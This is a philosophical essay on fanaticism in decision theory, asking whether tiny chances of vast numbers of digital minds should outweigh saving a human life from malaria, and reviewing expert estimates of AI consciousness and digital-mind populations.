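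Fanatics don't have to accept expected value theory, so Beckstead and Thomas generalise the game so that it works for any fanatic. The prizes x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> and so on grow fast enough that a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of x<sub>n</sub> is better than x<sub>n−1</sub> for certain. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist. For an expected value theorist, the first four could be 1, 5, 41 and 657 lives, since 5 is more than 4 × 1, 41 is more than 8 × 5, and 657 is more than 16 × 41. A more cautious fanatic would need prizes that grow faster.

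The whole gamble offers a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of x<sub>n</sub> and other prizes as well, so by stochastic dominance it is better than that chance alone. By transitivity, it is also better than getting x<sub>n−1</sub> for certain. This is true for every n, so the gamble is better than every prize it could yield. A fanatic who won 657 lives would exchange them for another play, which has a 50% chance of yielding only one life.

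This conflicts with prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Suppose there are two tickets for the gamble, each decided by its own coin. The first ticket is better than every possible outcome of the second, so by this principle it is better than the second. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the first, which is impossible.

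Weakening the conclusion to "at least as good" doesn't help. If we add one happy life to each prize on the second ticket, that ticket becomes better than the first by stochastic dominance. But the first ticket is still at least as good as any prize the second could yield, and much better than all but the largest if the prizes grow quickly enough. With the prizes above, it is strictly better than every prize, because adding one life to a prize never takes it past the next one in the sequence.

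Russell connects such cases to the value of information. Suppose that a fanatic can either take the second ticket now or wait to see what it pays and then choose between the two. If she waits, she will choose the first ticket whatever the second one pays, and she now considers the first ticket worse. So she would rather choose now than wait for more information, even though waiting has no other drawback.

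### What Russell and Goodsell prove

The two tickets also show that the premises of the Indology argument can't all be true. The second ticket is better than the first, but it is not better given any particular result of its own, so fanaticism violates negative reflection. Russell thus proves that stochastic dominance and negative reflection together rule out fanaticism. But the Indology argument derives fanaticism from these two principles, along with background independence and the assumption that changes in value in one place can always make up for changes elsewhere.

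Russell's other main result concerns the argument from distant galaxies, in which a timid person's choice depends on lives she can't affect. A natural way to rule this out is separability, the principle that adding the same prospect to both options never changes their ranking. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance. Russell credits the underlying proof to Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, and its application to population ethics to Zachary Goodsell (2021).

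Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a short version of the proof. Let H be a prospect on which we play the St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads and get nothing if it lands tails. Let T be a prospect on which we play the game if the coin lands tails and get nothing if it lands heads. H and T are equally good. Suppose there is also a second copy of H, in a distant galaxy, whose results always match those of the first.

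| Happy lives in total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with H + H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Probability with T + H | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

T + H is better than H + H by stochastic dominance, because it replaces a 50% chance of no lives with a 50% chance of two. But H and T are equally good, so separability implies that H + H and T + H are equally good too.

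The proof shows that separability is too strong for anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks that only the number of happy lives matters. It doesn't assume fanaticism, so it doesn't show that fanaticism is false. One could save separability by denying that only the number of happy lives matters. Russell describes a model in which the value of what happens nearby and the value of what happens far away each have an upper limit, and the two are added together. Fanaticism is then false, but no improvement to a distant galaxy that is already near its limit can make up for a large loss here.

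One could instead limit separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This excludes the St Petersburg game, but Russell shows that the limited principle still leads to fanaticism. Suppose we can either save one person for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. The same random event also determines how many people survive elsewhere, from zero to ten.

| Probability | 10% | 9% | 9% | … | 9% |
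|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| Risky option | 11 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Survivors elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |
| Safe option, total | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |
| Risky option, total | 11 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |

Under either option, the total is between 1 and 11. Ten of the columns have a probability of 9%, and one has 10%. The extra 1% falls on the worst total for the safe option and on the best total for the risky option, so the risky option is better by stochastic dominance. By the limited form of separability, it is also better when we leave out the survivors elsewhere. The same construction works for any probability above zero.

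Russell doubts that we have any reason to accept this principle except the idea that unaffected events are irrelevant, and that idea would equally support unlimited separability. He also proves that a weaker reflection principle, restricted to finitely many possibilities, leads to fanaticism about gains, losses or both when combined with background independence and some further assumptions. He is undecided about fanaticism itself, because plausible general principles count against it but restricted versions of them count in its favour.

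### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson accepts that unlimited separability is false. He also thinks the finite version is too weak, because our choices shouldn't depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. He instead proposes limiting separability to cases where the added prospect is probabilistically independent of both options, so that learning how the options turn out gives us no information about it.

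This excludes the example with H and T, because the distant copy of H depends on the same coin as the options. But it covers the Egyptology argument, since what happened in Egypt is independent of whether a gamble pays off today. Stochastic dominance and this limited principle therefore imply fanaticism. As far as Wilkinson can tell, the two principles are also consistent with fanaticism, though he gives no proof.

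Wilkinson also needs a reason that supports the limited principle more than the unlimited one. His best reason is that in the Egyptology case we are comparing the same two options whatever happened in Egypt, with the same amount of value added to every outcome. It is hard to see how not knowing that amount could change which option is better. With the two St Petersburg tickets, the comparison itself depends on what the second ticket yields. We could be comparing the first ticket with two lives, or six, or 42. Wilkinson can therefore reject negative reflection for the tickets but keep a weaker version for Egypt.

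This distinction is principled and answers Russell's charge that the restrictions have no motivation of their own. The drawback is that the argument now proves much more than fanaticism. For any two prospects with different expected values, there is an independent background that makes the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. Wilkinson acknowledges that his premises therefore imply almost every verdict of expected value theory. His original case for fanaticism was supposed to appeal to people who reject some of those verdicts, for example those who think it reasonable to save 900 people for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving 1,801. They now have to reject one of his premises, whatever they think about tiny probabilities.

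### Permissivism

Even if it is a mistake to insist on the safe option, it doesn't follow that one must take the long shot. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) treats fanaticism as a claim about which preferences rationality requires. Anti-fanaticism is the opposite requirement, that there be some good one prefers to have for certain over any prize whose probability is small enough. Permissivism is the view that rationality requires neither.

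Tarsney also thinks the usual examples are too simple. A voter's candidate is rarely certain to lose without her vote, and humanity is not certain to die out unless one donor acts. The voter and the donor each slightly change a probability that was already substantial. To cover such cases, anti-fanaticism must require that some sure improvement always be preferable to moving a tiny amount of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

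Suppose someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving more, however many more. There are 1,000 equally likely states, and she will save 1,001 people in each. We offer to add one life in every state in exchange for removing 1,001 lives from the first state. She accepts, and we repeat the offer for each of the other states. After 1,000 trades, every state has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so she will save 1,000 people for certain instead of 1,001.

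She preferred each trade to keeping what she had, but she must prefer the original arrangement to the last, so her preferences form a cycle. To rule this out, Tarsney needs to assume only that rational preferences contain no cycles, that a better certain outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that every outcome can be improved. These assumptions are weaker than those behind the arguments for fanaticism. He doesn't completely dismiss accepting cycles, because an anti-fanatic who ignores only differences below 10<sup>−15</sup> could avoid any cycle shorter than 10<sup>15</sup> steps.

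The result also affects theories that look anti-fanatical. Tail discounting ignores a tiny chance of survival when extinction is otherwise certain, but if the risk of extinction is 50%, it gives a tiny reduction in that risk as much weight as expected value theory does.

None of this establishes fanaticism. The person in the example must fail to prefer at least one trade, but she need not prefer to refuse it, because her preferences may be incomplete. Russell illustrates incomparability with a choice between a moving one-person show and a three-day hike. Neither seems better, but they aren't equally good either, since adding a free sticker to one doesn't settle the choice. Tarsney shows that even if preferences are complete and transitive, the argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, which bounded utility satisfies.

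The permissivism that Tarsney recommends allows such gaps in preference between safe options and long shots. In a version of Dyson's Wager with a finite prize, it lets the donor either buy bednets or fund the research into positronium minds, however many blissful digital lives are at stake. Because the options are not tied, either choice may still be permissible even if the nets would save two lives instead of one.

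She can't adopt a fixed preference for sure improvements over every small shift in probability, because that is anti-fanaticism and leads to the cycle. Tarsney suggests she let each choice shape her later preferences. If she chooses one option over another, she ranks it as at least as good from then on. She could then accept the first 999 trades in the example but would have to refuse the last. Her earlier choices would commit her to ranking her current position at least as high as the original one, and the original is better than where the last trade leads. A donor could likewise pass up long shots on digital minds for a very long time, but not necessarily forever.

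Permissivism also faces the Egyptology problem. With enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe, the long shot may become better by stochastic dominance. The donor would then no longer be permitted to buy the nets, for reasons unrelated to malaria or positronium. However, at odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, a Cauchy distribution describing that uncertainty would need a scale of around 10<sup>100</sup> lives, so whether this ever happens depends on how wide our uncertainty about the universe is.

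Permissivists can respond to the Indology case more easily, since they already have a reason to reject negative reflection. Suppose one coin gamble gives a hike with a sticker on heads and a show on tails, while another gives a show on heads and a hike on tails. The first gamble is better by stochastic dominance. Yet, contrary to negative reflection, it is not better given heads, because a hike with a sticker is not better than a show, or given tails, because a show is not better than a hike. Russell notes that, with one further assumption, a similar argument applies to gaps between risky options.

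Incomplete preferences also weaken Wilkinson's complaint about sensitivity. It sounds absurd to say that an enormous prize is no better than a slightly more probable trivial good if this means that the trivial good is at least as good. It sounds less absurd if it means that neither is better and they are not equally good. The only reason Tarsney gives for preferring permissivism to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive, and he does not answer Wilkinson's arguments.

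## What must be added to fanaticism to give digital minds priority?

Suppose the donor accepts fanaticism and faces a version of Dyson's Wager with a finite prize. She believes that, however unlikely the positronium research is to succeed, some finite prize would make that chance better than saving a life from malaria. This doesn't yet tell her where to send the $2,000, because fanaticism doesn't specify how large the prize must be or imply that anything she could pay for might produce it.

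The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue can raise the prize to offset low odds, but the payoff of research into digital minds can't be adjusted this way. If the research succeeds, it will lead to some finite number of minds, and that number may be too small to make up for the low probability of success.

### The missing premises

To conclude that she ought to put digital minds ahead of the person at risk of malaria, the donor needs at least six more premises:

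1. There is some chance, above zero, that the digital minds in question would be moral patients.
2. The value of their lives grows without limit as their number grows.
3. Enough of them are at stake to make up for the actual odds.
4. Her donation shifts the odds in the right direction.
5. No rival use of the money is better still.
6. She ought to choose the better prospect.

A nonzero chance is a weak requirement. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now. It says current AI systems could be moral patients only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the requirements of those theories in some non-obvious way. Someone who agrees will have a low credence that today's systems matter morally, but it should be zero only if she is certain that neither condition holds.

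The premise about unlimited value excludes many fanatics. Wilkinson lists several theories of value that lead to fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value theory, but they differ on which outcomes are enormously good. According to maximin, for example, a world is as good as the life of its worst-off member. A fanatic who accepts maximin would gamble on a tiny chance of vastly improving the worst life, but not on a tiny chance of adding a trillion happy digital minds, because new people can't make the worst-off person better off. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, so a huge population of barely contented minds could make the world worse.

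Digital lives could take priority in a particular case even if their total value had a limit, provided the limit was high enough given the odds. If their total value has no limit, some number of them would be enough to take priority however low the odds.

Fanaticism compares a long shot with a sure thing. It doesn't settle whether a donor's money makes a good digital future more or less likely, or how to rank one long shot against another. It also concerns only which prospect is better, so she could accept it and still deny that she must choose the better one. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think that one often ought to choose the best prospect, but they say they are not committed to this as a general rule.

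### A long shot worth one human life

Some invented numbers show how the premises fit together. Suppose the donor has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that a certain kind of digital mind would matter morally. Her donation would raise the probability that a population of these minds will exist by 10<sup>−15</sup>. There would be 10<sup>20</sup> of them, and each life, if it matters at all, would be worth 0.01 of a human life. The expected value of the donation, in human lives, is

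> 0.001 × 10<sup>−15</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup> × 0.01 = 1.

According to expected value theory, the research is exactly as good as saving one person for certain. It would be better with a few more minds, but with only 10<sup>19</sup> it would be worth a tenth of a life, and the donor should buy bednets instead. She is just as much a fanatic in either case, so fanaticism can't settle the choice.

If c is her credence that the minds matter, d the shift in probability, and w the worth of each life, the research is better than saving one person when the number of minds exceeds 1/(c × d × w).

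Each life could be worth much more than 0.01 of a human life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) introduce the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might qualify because it is cheap to run, thinks thousands of times faster than a human, or can feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. If each life in the example were worth 100 human lives, 10<sup>16</sup> of them would be enough.

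### Fanatics who demand longer odds be paid for more dearly

A fanatic can reject this calculation, because fanaticism does not require maximizing expected value. She could, for example, follow Buchak's theory of risk, which multiplies the utility of a single prize by a weight r(p) instead of by its probability p.

Suppose the donor uses r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> and her utility is proportional to the value of the lives. If the minds would not exist without her, the chance that her donation creates minds that matter is 0.001 × 10<sup>−15</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>, which she weights as 10<sup>−36</sup>. For the research to be better than saving one person, the number of minds N must satisfy

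> 10<sup>−36</sup> × N × 0.01 > 1.

She needs more than 10<sup>38</sup> minds, a billion billion times as many as before. But she is still a fanatic, because her utility has no upper limit. She would escape fanaticism only if r gave zero weight to some positive probabilities. Buchak's formal theory rules this out by requiring r to increase with p, though Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak relaxes this requirement in some discussions.

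Squaring the probability doesn't always make the donor require so many minds. Suppose there is an even chance that the minds will exist whatever she does. The probability that they will exist and matter is then 0.0005 without her donation and 0.0005 + 10<sup>−18</sup> with it. The squares of these probabilities differ by about 2 × 0.0005 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, or 10<sup>−21</sup>, so about 10<sup>23</sup> minds are enough. Tarsney observes that real choices often slightly change a probability that was already substantial. This therefore matters greatly to a risk-averse fanatic but not at all to someone who maximizes expected value.

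The effect can reverse when the minds would suffer. Suppose the donation would remove a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance that digital minds will exist, matter and have bad lives, each 0.01 times as bad as a human life is good. Without her help, the chance of avoiding this disaster is 1 − 10<sup>−18</sup>. Squaring it gives roughly 1 − 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, so in effect she counts the disaster at twice its probability. About 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> minds would then outweigh one human life, half as many as expected value theory requires.

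In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck finds the same pattern with animals. Aversion to the worst outcomes favours helping numerous animals that are unlikely to be sentient, even more strongly than expected value does, while aversion to having no effect favours animals whose sentience is more certain. So which animals a cautious donor favours depends on whether she most fears a catastrophe or a wasted donation.

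A fanatic could also have a utility function that grows without limit but very slowly. If the utility of saving n lives is the base-10 logarithm of n + 1, saving one person has a utility of about 0.3. To match that, a prize with a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of success must have a utility of about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, so the number of lives saved would need about 300 quadrillion digits. The table shows how many digital minds would match one human life for each kind of donor.

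| The donor's attitude | Digital minds needed |
|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Squares probabilities; the minds would not otherwise exist | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Squares probabilities; even chance that the minds exist anyway | about 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Squares probabilities; the aim is to prevent bad lives | about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Logarithmic utility | a number with about 300 quadrillion digits |
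| Utility of n/(n + 1,000), which has an upper limit | no number is enough |

Only the last donor rejects fanaticism. The donor with logarithmic utility accepts it, yet it is hard to imagine a finite population of digital minds large enough for her to give up the bednets at these odds.

### Fanaticism about value and recklessness about one good

Whether fanaticism covers digital minds depends on the formulation. Beckstead and Thomas define recklessness for one type of payoff and one baseline, so a theory can be reckless about human lives but not about digital ones.

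For example, suppose a world with h good human lives and d good digital lives has a value of

> h + 10<sup>9</sup> × d/(d + 10<sup>12</sup>).

On one view, digital lives together never add as much value as a billion human lives, however many there are. Combined with expected value theory, this view is reckless about human lives and timid about digital ones. Whether a theory is reckless about digital lives can also depend on the baseline. If digital lives counted only when nobody was in extreme poverty, a theory might be reckless about them in a rich world but not in ours.

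Wilkinson's version of fanaticism concerns value itself, whatever produces it, and he describes it as slightly stronger than the earlier formulations by Bostrom and Beckstead. The theory in the example is fanatical in Wilkinson's sense because enough human lives can produce any amount of value, even though digital minds can't. Under the totalism that Wilkinson assumes, digital minds can too, so fanaticism applies to them automatically.

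Getting from recklessness about human lives to favoring long shots on digital minds requires an assumption about how human and digital lives compare. Suppose that for any number of human lives, some number of digital lives is at least as good. Recklessness implies that, for any probability p above zero, there is some number k such that a p chance of saving k people is better than saving one for certain. By assumption, some number n of digital lives is at least as good as saving k people. By stochastic dominance, a p chance of n digital lives is then at least as good as a p chance of saving k people, so by transitivity it is better than saving one person for certain.

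The assumption is weak because it allows each digital mind to count for arbitrarily little compared with a human being. It could take a trillion digital minds to match one human being, as long as two trillion match two, and so on. The view with a limit of a billion lives avoids the conclusion by denying that any number of digital minds could match two billion people.

### Certainty that machines don't matter

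A donor who accepts fanaticism can still deny that digital minds take priority by rejecting another premise. The simplest way is to be certain that computers can't be conscious and that only conscious beings matter. That makes c zero, so digital minds wouldn't take priority no matter how many there could be.

Near-certainty that the minds don't matter isn't enough for her. A credence of one in a trillion that they do matter raises the number needed from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>29</sup>, which changes the answer only if the larger number is out of reach. She needs a credence of exactly zero on a question about which experts disagree. That credence would also be permanent under the standard rule for learning from evidence. The rule multiplies her credence by a number that reflects how well each hypothesis predicted what she observed, so zero stays zero and no discovery about brains or computers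 could change her mind.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, argues that we could reasonably be confident enough that some current AI systems have wellbeing to make the risk of harming them unacceptably high. It also holds that our uncertainty about their wellbeing may never go away. Someone could think this level of confidence is far too high and still find a credence of zero indefensible.

Even certainty that digital minds aren't conscious wouldn't be enough, because consciousness might not be necessary for mattering morally. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A creature that experiences only a faint brightness may have no moral claim on us, whereas a being with real desires can arguably be benefited or harmed, and desire may not require experience. Shulman and Bostrom point out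 that we can attribute preferences to a machine without controversial assumptions about its consciousness. Some of these preferences would be very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A donor might deny that satisfying such a preference benefits anyone, but she would need to be certain of that too.

The donor could instead adopt a test for moral concern that doesn't depend on consciousness. *digital minds a quickstart guide* describes one such test, the Precarity Guideline proposed by Dorsch and colleagues, under which an entity is entitled to care if it depends on continuous exchange with its environment to rebuild its own unstable parts. Living things do this and ordinary computers don't. The donor can apply the test without settling what machines feel, but as a reply to the fanatical argument it has the same weakness as before. If she is 99.9% confident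 that the test is right, she still gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to its being wrong, which is the same credence as in the example.

Some decision theorists would let her ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if her credence in it is above zero. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers this approach for moral theories and argues that it isn't a straightforward solution there. To exclude digital minds this way, she would have to claim to know that none of them could matter, which is hardly easier to defend than being certain of it.

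### Person-affecting views

The wager concerns minds that don't exist yet. According to a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to existing people and no moral reason to create new ones, however happy they would be. On this view, the 10<sup>20</sup> minds add nothing to the case for the research. Shulman and Bostrom add that such a view gives us a duty not to create these minds if doing so would harm people alive today.

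This view has implications that few people accept. It implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and may have a reason not to if doing so would make people alive now worse off. It also implies that we have no reason, for the sake of the minds themselves, to avoid creating digital minds whose lives would be full of suffering.

Weaker versions, which give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, are easier to believe but do little to stop the argument. If existing people count a million times as much as possible ones, the number of minds needed rises from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, but a fanatic who accepts this weighting is still fanatical about creating digital minds.

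Asymmetric versions hold that we have strong reasons not to create bad lives but no corresponding reason to create good ones, so they rule out gambles on blissful positronium minds. However, if the 10<sup>20</sup> minds would have bad lives, each as bad as 0.01 of a human life is good, then reducing the probability of their existence by 10<sup>−15</sup> is worth one human life again. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on asymmetric views, we should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with enormously bad lives. A fanatic who adopts such a view would therefore still take long shots on behalf of digital minds, but to prevent bad lives rather than to create good ones.

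Uncertainty makes asymmetric views harder to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of what they imply when we don't know whether a potential life will be good or bad. Suppose a new mind has a 99% chance of a good life and a 1% chance of an equally bad one. If only the bad life counts, creating the mind is a mistake, and by the same reasoning so is having a child. If good lives can make up for bad ones, this problem is less severe, but we may have to create happy minds to offset others' suffering. Shulman and Bostrom describe views of this kind, which require us to keep the future's total wellbeing above zero.

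None of these views restricts what we owe to digital minds that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the complications about creating people no longer apply once the minds exist. An existing mind could also gain a great deal from being run faster. If it had thousands of years of experience in each calendar year, a person-affecting view would have to count those years as benefits to an existing individual.

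Wilkinson lists narrow person-affecting views among the theories that can lead to fanaticism, because an existing person's life could in principle be good without limit. To block every long shot, the donor would also need to limit how much value a single life can contribute. Only finitely many people exist, so the total value at stake in her choice would then have an upper limit. She would no longer be a fanatic about that choice, and would have to answer the objections to timidity.

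### A limit on the value of digital lives

A more targeted response is to cap the total value of digital lives, but not of human lives, as in the formula above. At odds of 10<sup>−18</sup>, any number of digital minds would then add at most a billionth of a human life in expected value, so the donor buys the bednets. She can still be a fanatic about saving human lives. A fixed discount on each digital life would not have the same effect, since it only changes how many digital minds are needed to outweigh the bednets.

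The limit on the total value of digital lives has to be very low to stop them from outweighing human beings at less extreme odds. If the limit is a billion human lives, a large enough digital population still outweighs one person whenever its probability is above one in a billion. To prevent any digital population with a 1% probability from outweighing one person, the limit could be no higher than 100 human lives.

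A limit also makes the importance of one mind depend on how many others there are. In the formula above, the first digital life is worth about a thousandth of a human life. Once there are 10<sup>15</sup> digital lives, another is worth about a billionth, even if its experiences are identical. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who objects to such limits on the grounds that one can always consider more orphans who would benefit from one's decision, and their wellbeing matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. It is hard to see why this should be true of orphans but not of emulated human minds.

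Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two minds that work in the same way and have the same experiences are moral equals, whatever they are made of. A limit on digital value violates the spirit of this principle and probably the letter. If people had their brains emulated, for instance, their lives would begin to count towards the limit, even if their experiences had not changed. Digital minds may often be very different from ours, and Shulman and Bostrom agree that such differences can justify different treatment. But the differences would justify it only for particular kinds of mind, not for everything that runs on a computer.

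The fanatic who adopts the limit also keeps most of her earlier problems. Because she is timid about digital minds, sometimes no increase in the number she would help can make up for a slightly lower chance of helping them, and the value of helping them can depend on what exists in distant galaxies. She is still reckless about human beings, so she has to accept that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes. She should also still give up the bednets for a very small chance of a vast future population of biological humans.

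### Doubts about the theory of value itself

Both person-affecting views and limits on digital value are controversial, and a reasonable person will give some credence to totalism. Beckstead and Thomas show that even a little may be too much. Suppose that each theory the donor takes seriously ranks prospects by expected utility, and that her own preferences do so too. Suppose also that she prefers one prospect to another whenever some theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower, and weakly prefers it whenever every theory ranks it at least as high. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of those of the theories:

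> u = α<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>,

where every weight α is above zero. If just one of the theories has no upper limit on the value of digital lives, neither does u, and she must be reckless about them.

For example, suppose the donor has 99% credence in a view that gives digital minds no value and 1% credence in totalism, the argument's theory of value, and weights them by those credences. If both theories give a human life a value of 1, she needs 10<sup>22</sup> minds instead of 10<sup>20</sup>, which is 100 times as many.

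The proof assumes that none of the theories treats a larger digital population as bad without limit. If one did, it might cancel out totalism, and the donor's preferences would depend on which theory had more weight.

Baker reaches a similar conclusion about a popular rule for moral uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness" (the strength of the moral reasons for it, weighted by one's credence in each theory). One possible defense of this rule is that every rational person's utility has a limit, so every serious moral theory must have one too. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each additional happy day equally, however many one has, which requires utility without a limit. Even if this reply is wrong, he thinks we can't be certain that it is, so the rule still takes theories without a limit into account.

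Baker counts this against the rule, and a donor who wants to stop at 99% confidence can also reject the rule. Beckstead and Thomas mention an alternative, My Favourite Theory, under which her preferences should follow the theory she has the most credence in. She could then ignore totalism. But if she were considering only two theories, she would ignore it just as completely at a credence of 49%, and a slight change in her credence could reverse her whole view of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think a sensible treatment of moral uncertainty would more plausibly set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even for someone who thinks it would probably be better to spend everything on super-beneficiaries.

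### Permission to choose the worse prospect

The donor could instead accept that the research is the better prospect but deny that she must fund it. Many moral theories include prerogatives, which permit people to do less than the most good they can, and constraints, which forbid some ways of doing good. Tarsney's permissivism differs because it does not require her to rank the research above the bednets.

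As Shulman and Bostrom note, deontological theories often hold that giving one's own resources to whoever would gain the most goes beyond duty, and that doing the same with other people's resources is wrong. But the usual reason for not requiring people to give this way is that morality shouldn't demand too much of the giver. The donor has already decided to give the $2,000 away, and both options cost her the same, so she needs a reason that favours humans in particular.

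Perhaps members of a species or community may favour their own. Shulman and Bostrom say that this resembles how states treat citizens and foreigners, but warn that people have used similar positions to justify the oppression of many human groups and the abuse of animals. Basing the preference on social ties instead of species would avoid a bare prejudice, but it wouldn't reliably favour humans. Digital minds may one day work as advisers, administrators and personal assistants, and a donor in a rich country could have closer ties to them than to strangers on the other side of the world, including the people the bednets would protect.

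A prerogative also permits, but does not require, the donor to buy bednets. Another fanatic may fund the research instead and leave someone to die of malaria. On this view, neither does anything wrong, and both agree that the second chose the better prospect.

Constraints are more demanding, since they forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. A constraint against killing would forbid a fanatic to kill a person for a tiny chance of creating a vast digital population. But many deontologists think that failing to save someone is different from killing them. If they are right, this constraint has no bearing on the donor's choice and doesn't protect human beings from neglect.

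An absolute constraint against killing innocent people also needs a rule for acts that carry a tiny risk of killing one, a problem raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Forbidding every such risk would rule out driving to work. Forbidding only risks above one in a million would permit a million separate acts that each carried half that risk, even though together they would have about a 39% chance of killing at least one person if the risks were independent. Weighing the risk against the benefits avoids both problems, but a large enough benefit might then justify imposing the risk, which is what the constraint was supposed to prevent.

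Constraints may also protect digital minds from us. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* considers the principle that beings with at least a human capacity for conscious practical deliberation deserve at least equal rights with humans. Deontologists and contract theorists commonly accept something like this principle, and it would apply to an AI system with that capacity no matter how few such systems there were. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* similarly argues that imposing a 1% risk of serious wrongs on emulated brains needs a justification, even for people who don't think expected value should settle every decision. A donor who appeals to rights to resist fanaticism may therefore have obligations to digital minds that don't depend on tiny probabilities or enormous numbers.

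## How probable are digital minds, and how many could there be?

The donor's calculation used invented numbers: a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the minds would matter, a 10<sup>−15</sup> shift in the probability that they exist, and a population of 10<sup>20</sup>. Researchers have published estimates of several such quantities, and some of the probabilities are high enough to take seriously without fanaticism.

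### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad conducted their survey in February and March 2025. The 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked participants to count only minds that originated on Earth and have at least roughly the capacity for welfare of a typical human. This excludes computers with only faint experiences, so the estimates are probably lower than they would be if all digital minds counted.

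The median estimate was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and 73% that someone will eventually create them. For particular years, the medians were:

| Digital minds exist by | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Many participants allowed for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building digital minds, so their estimates would be higher if they assumed that civilisation survives.

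Caviola and Saad recruited participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI organisations, and by contacting people who had published on AI welfare. The median probability given for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and scientists, and 15% among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to show much, but we would expect this pattern if people who believe in digital minds are more likely to study them. However, Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050. Members of the US public gave the same median estimate.

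Participants also estimated how quickly the collective welfare capacity of digital minds, meaning how much they could gain or suffer in total, would grow. The median estimates were that it would match the capacity of 1,000 humans one year after the first digital mind, a million after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A few participants expected much slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

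The fast estimates were based partly on the idea that the computers needed for one digital mind could soon run many. If a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, which participants put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a trillion of them need 10<sup>27</sup>. Participants cited estimates that each year the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6 times and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined factor of about 14. At that rate, a population limited only by computing power would grow from a thousand to a trillion in about eight years. This is close to the nine years between the corresponding medians, although the computing power used for the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's total supply.

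These forecasts assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. One participant pointed out that if this happens, digital minds are probably easy to make. However, *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, raises the possibility that the designs that produce consciousness will have little commercial value, in which case digital minds might remain curiosities.

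### AI systems that already exist

The survey's 4.5% figure for 2025 implies that digital minds may already exist. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in more detail. The model combines 13 "stances", which are theories of consciousness or looser views about what indicates it. The stances give different weights to 20 general features, such as intelligence and similarity to living things. Evidence for these features comes from 206 indicators that are easier to observe.

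Six experts estimated the probability that the large language models of 2024 have each indicator, and ten more did so for some of the indicators. The statistical model draws many random sets of indicators from these estimates, updates a starting probability on each set, and averages the results across stances. With a starting probability of 1 in 6, the median result was 8% for the language models, 85% for humans, about 50% for chickens, and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

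Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the 8% figure. They chose a starting probability of 1 in 6 because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and do not claim it is correct. They are more confident in the direction and strength of the evidence, which they express as a likelihood ratio of 0.43. The evidence is therefore 0.43 times as probable if the systems are conscious as it is if they are not. A probability of 1 in 6 is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 0.086, or a probability of about 8%.

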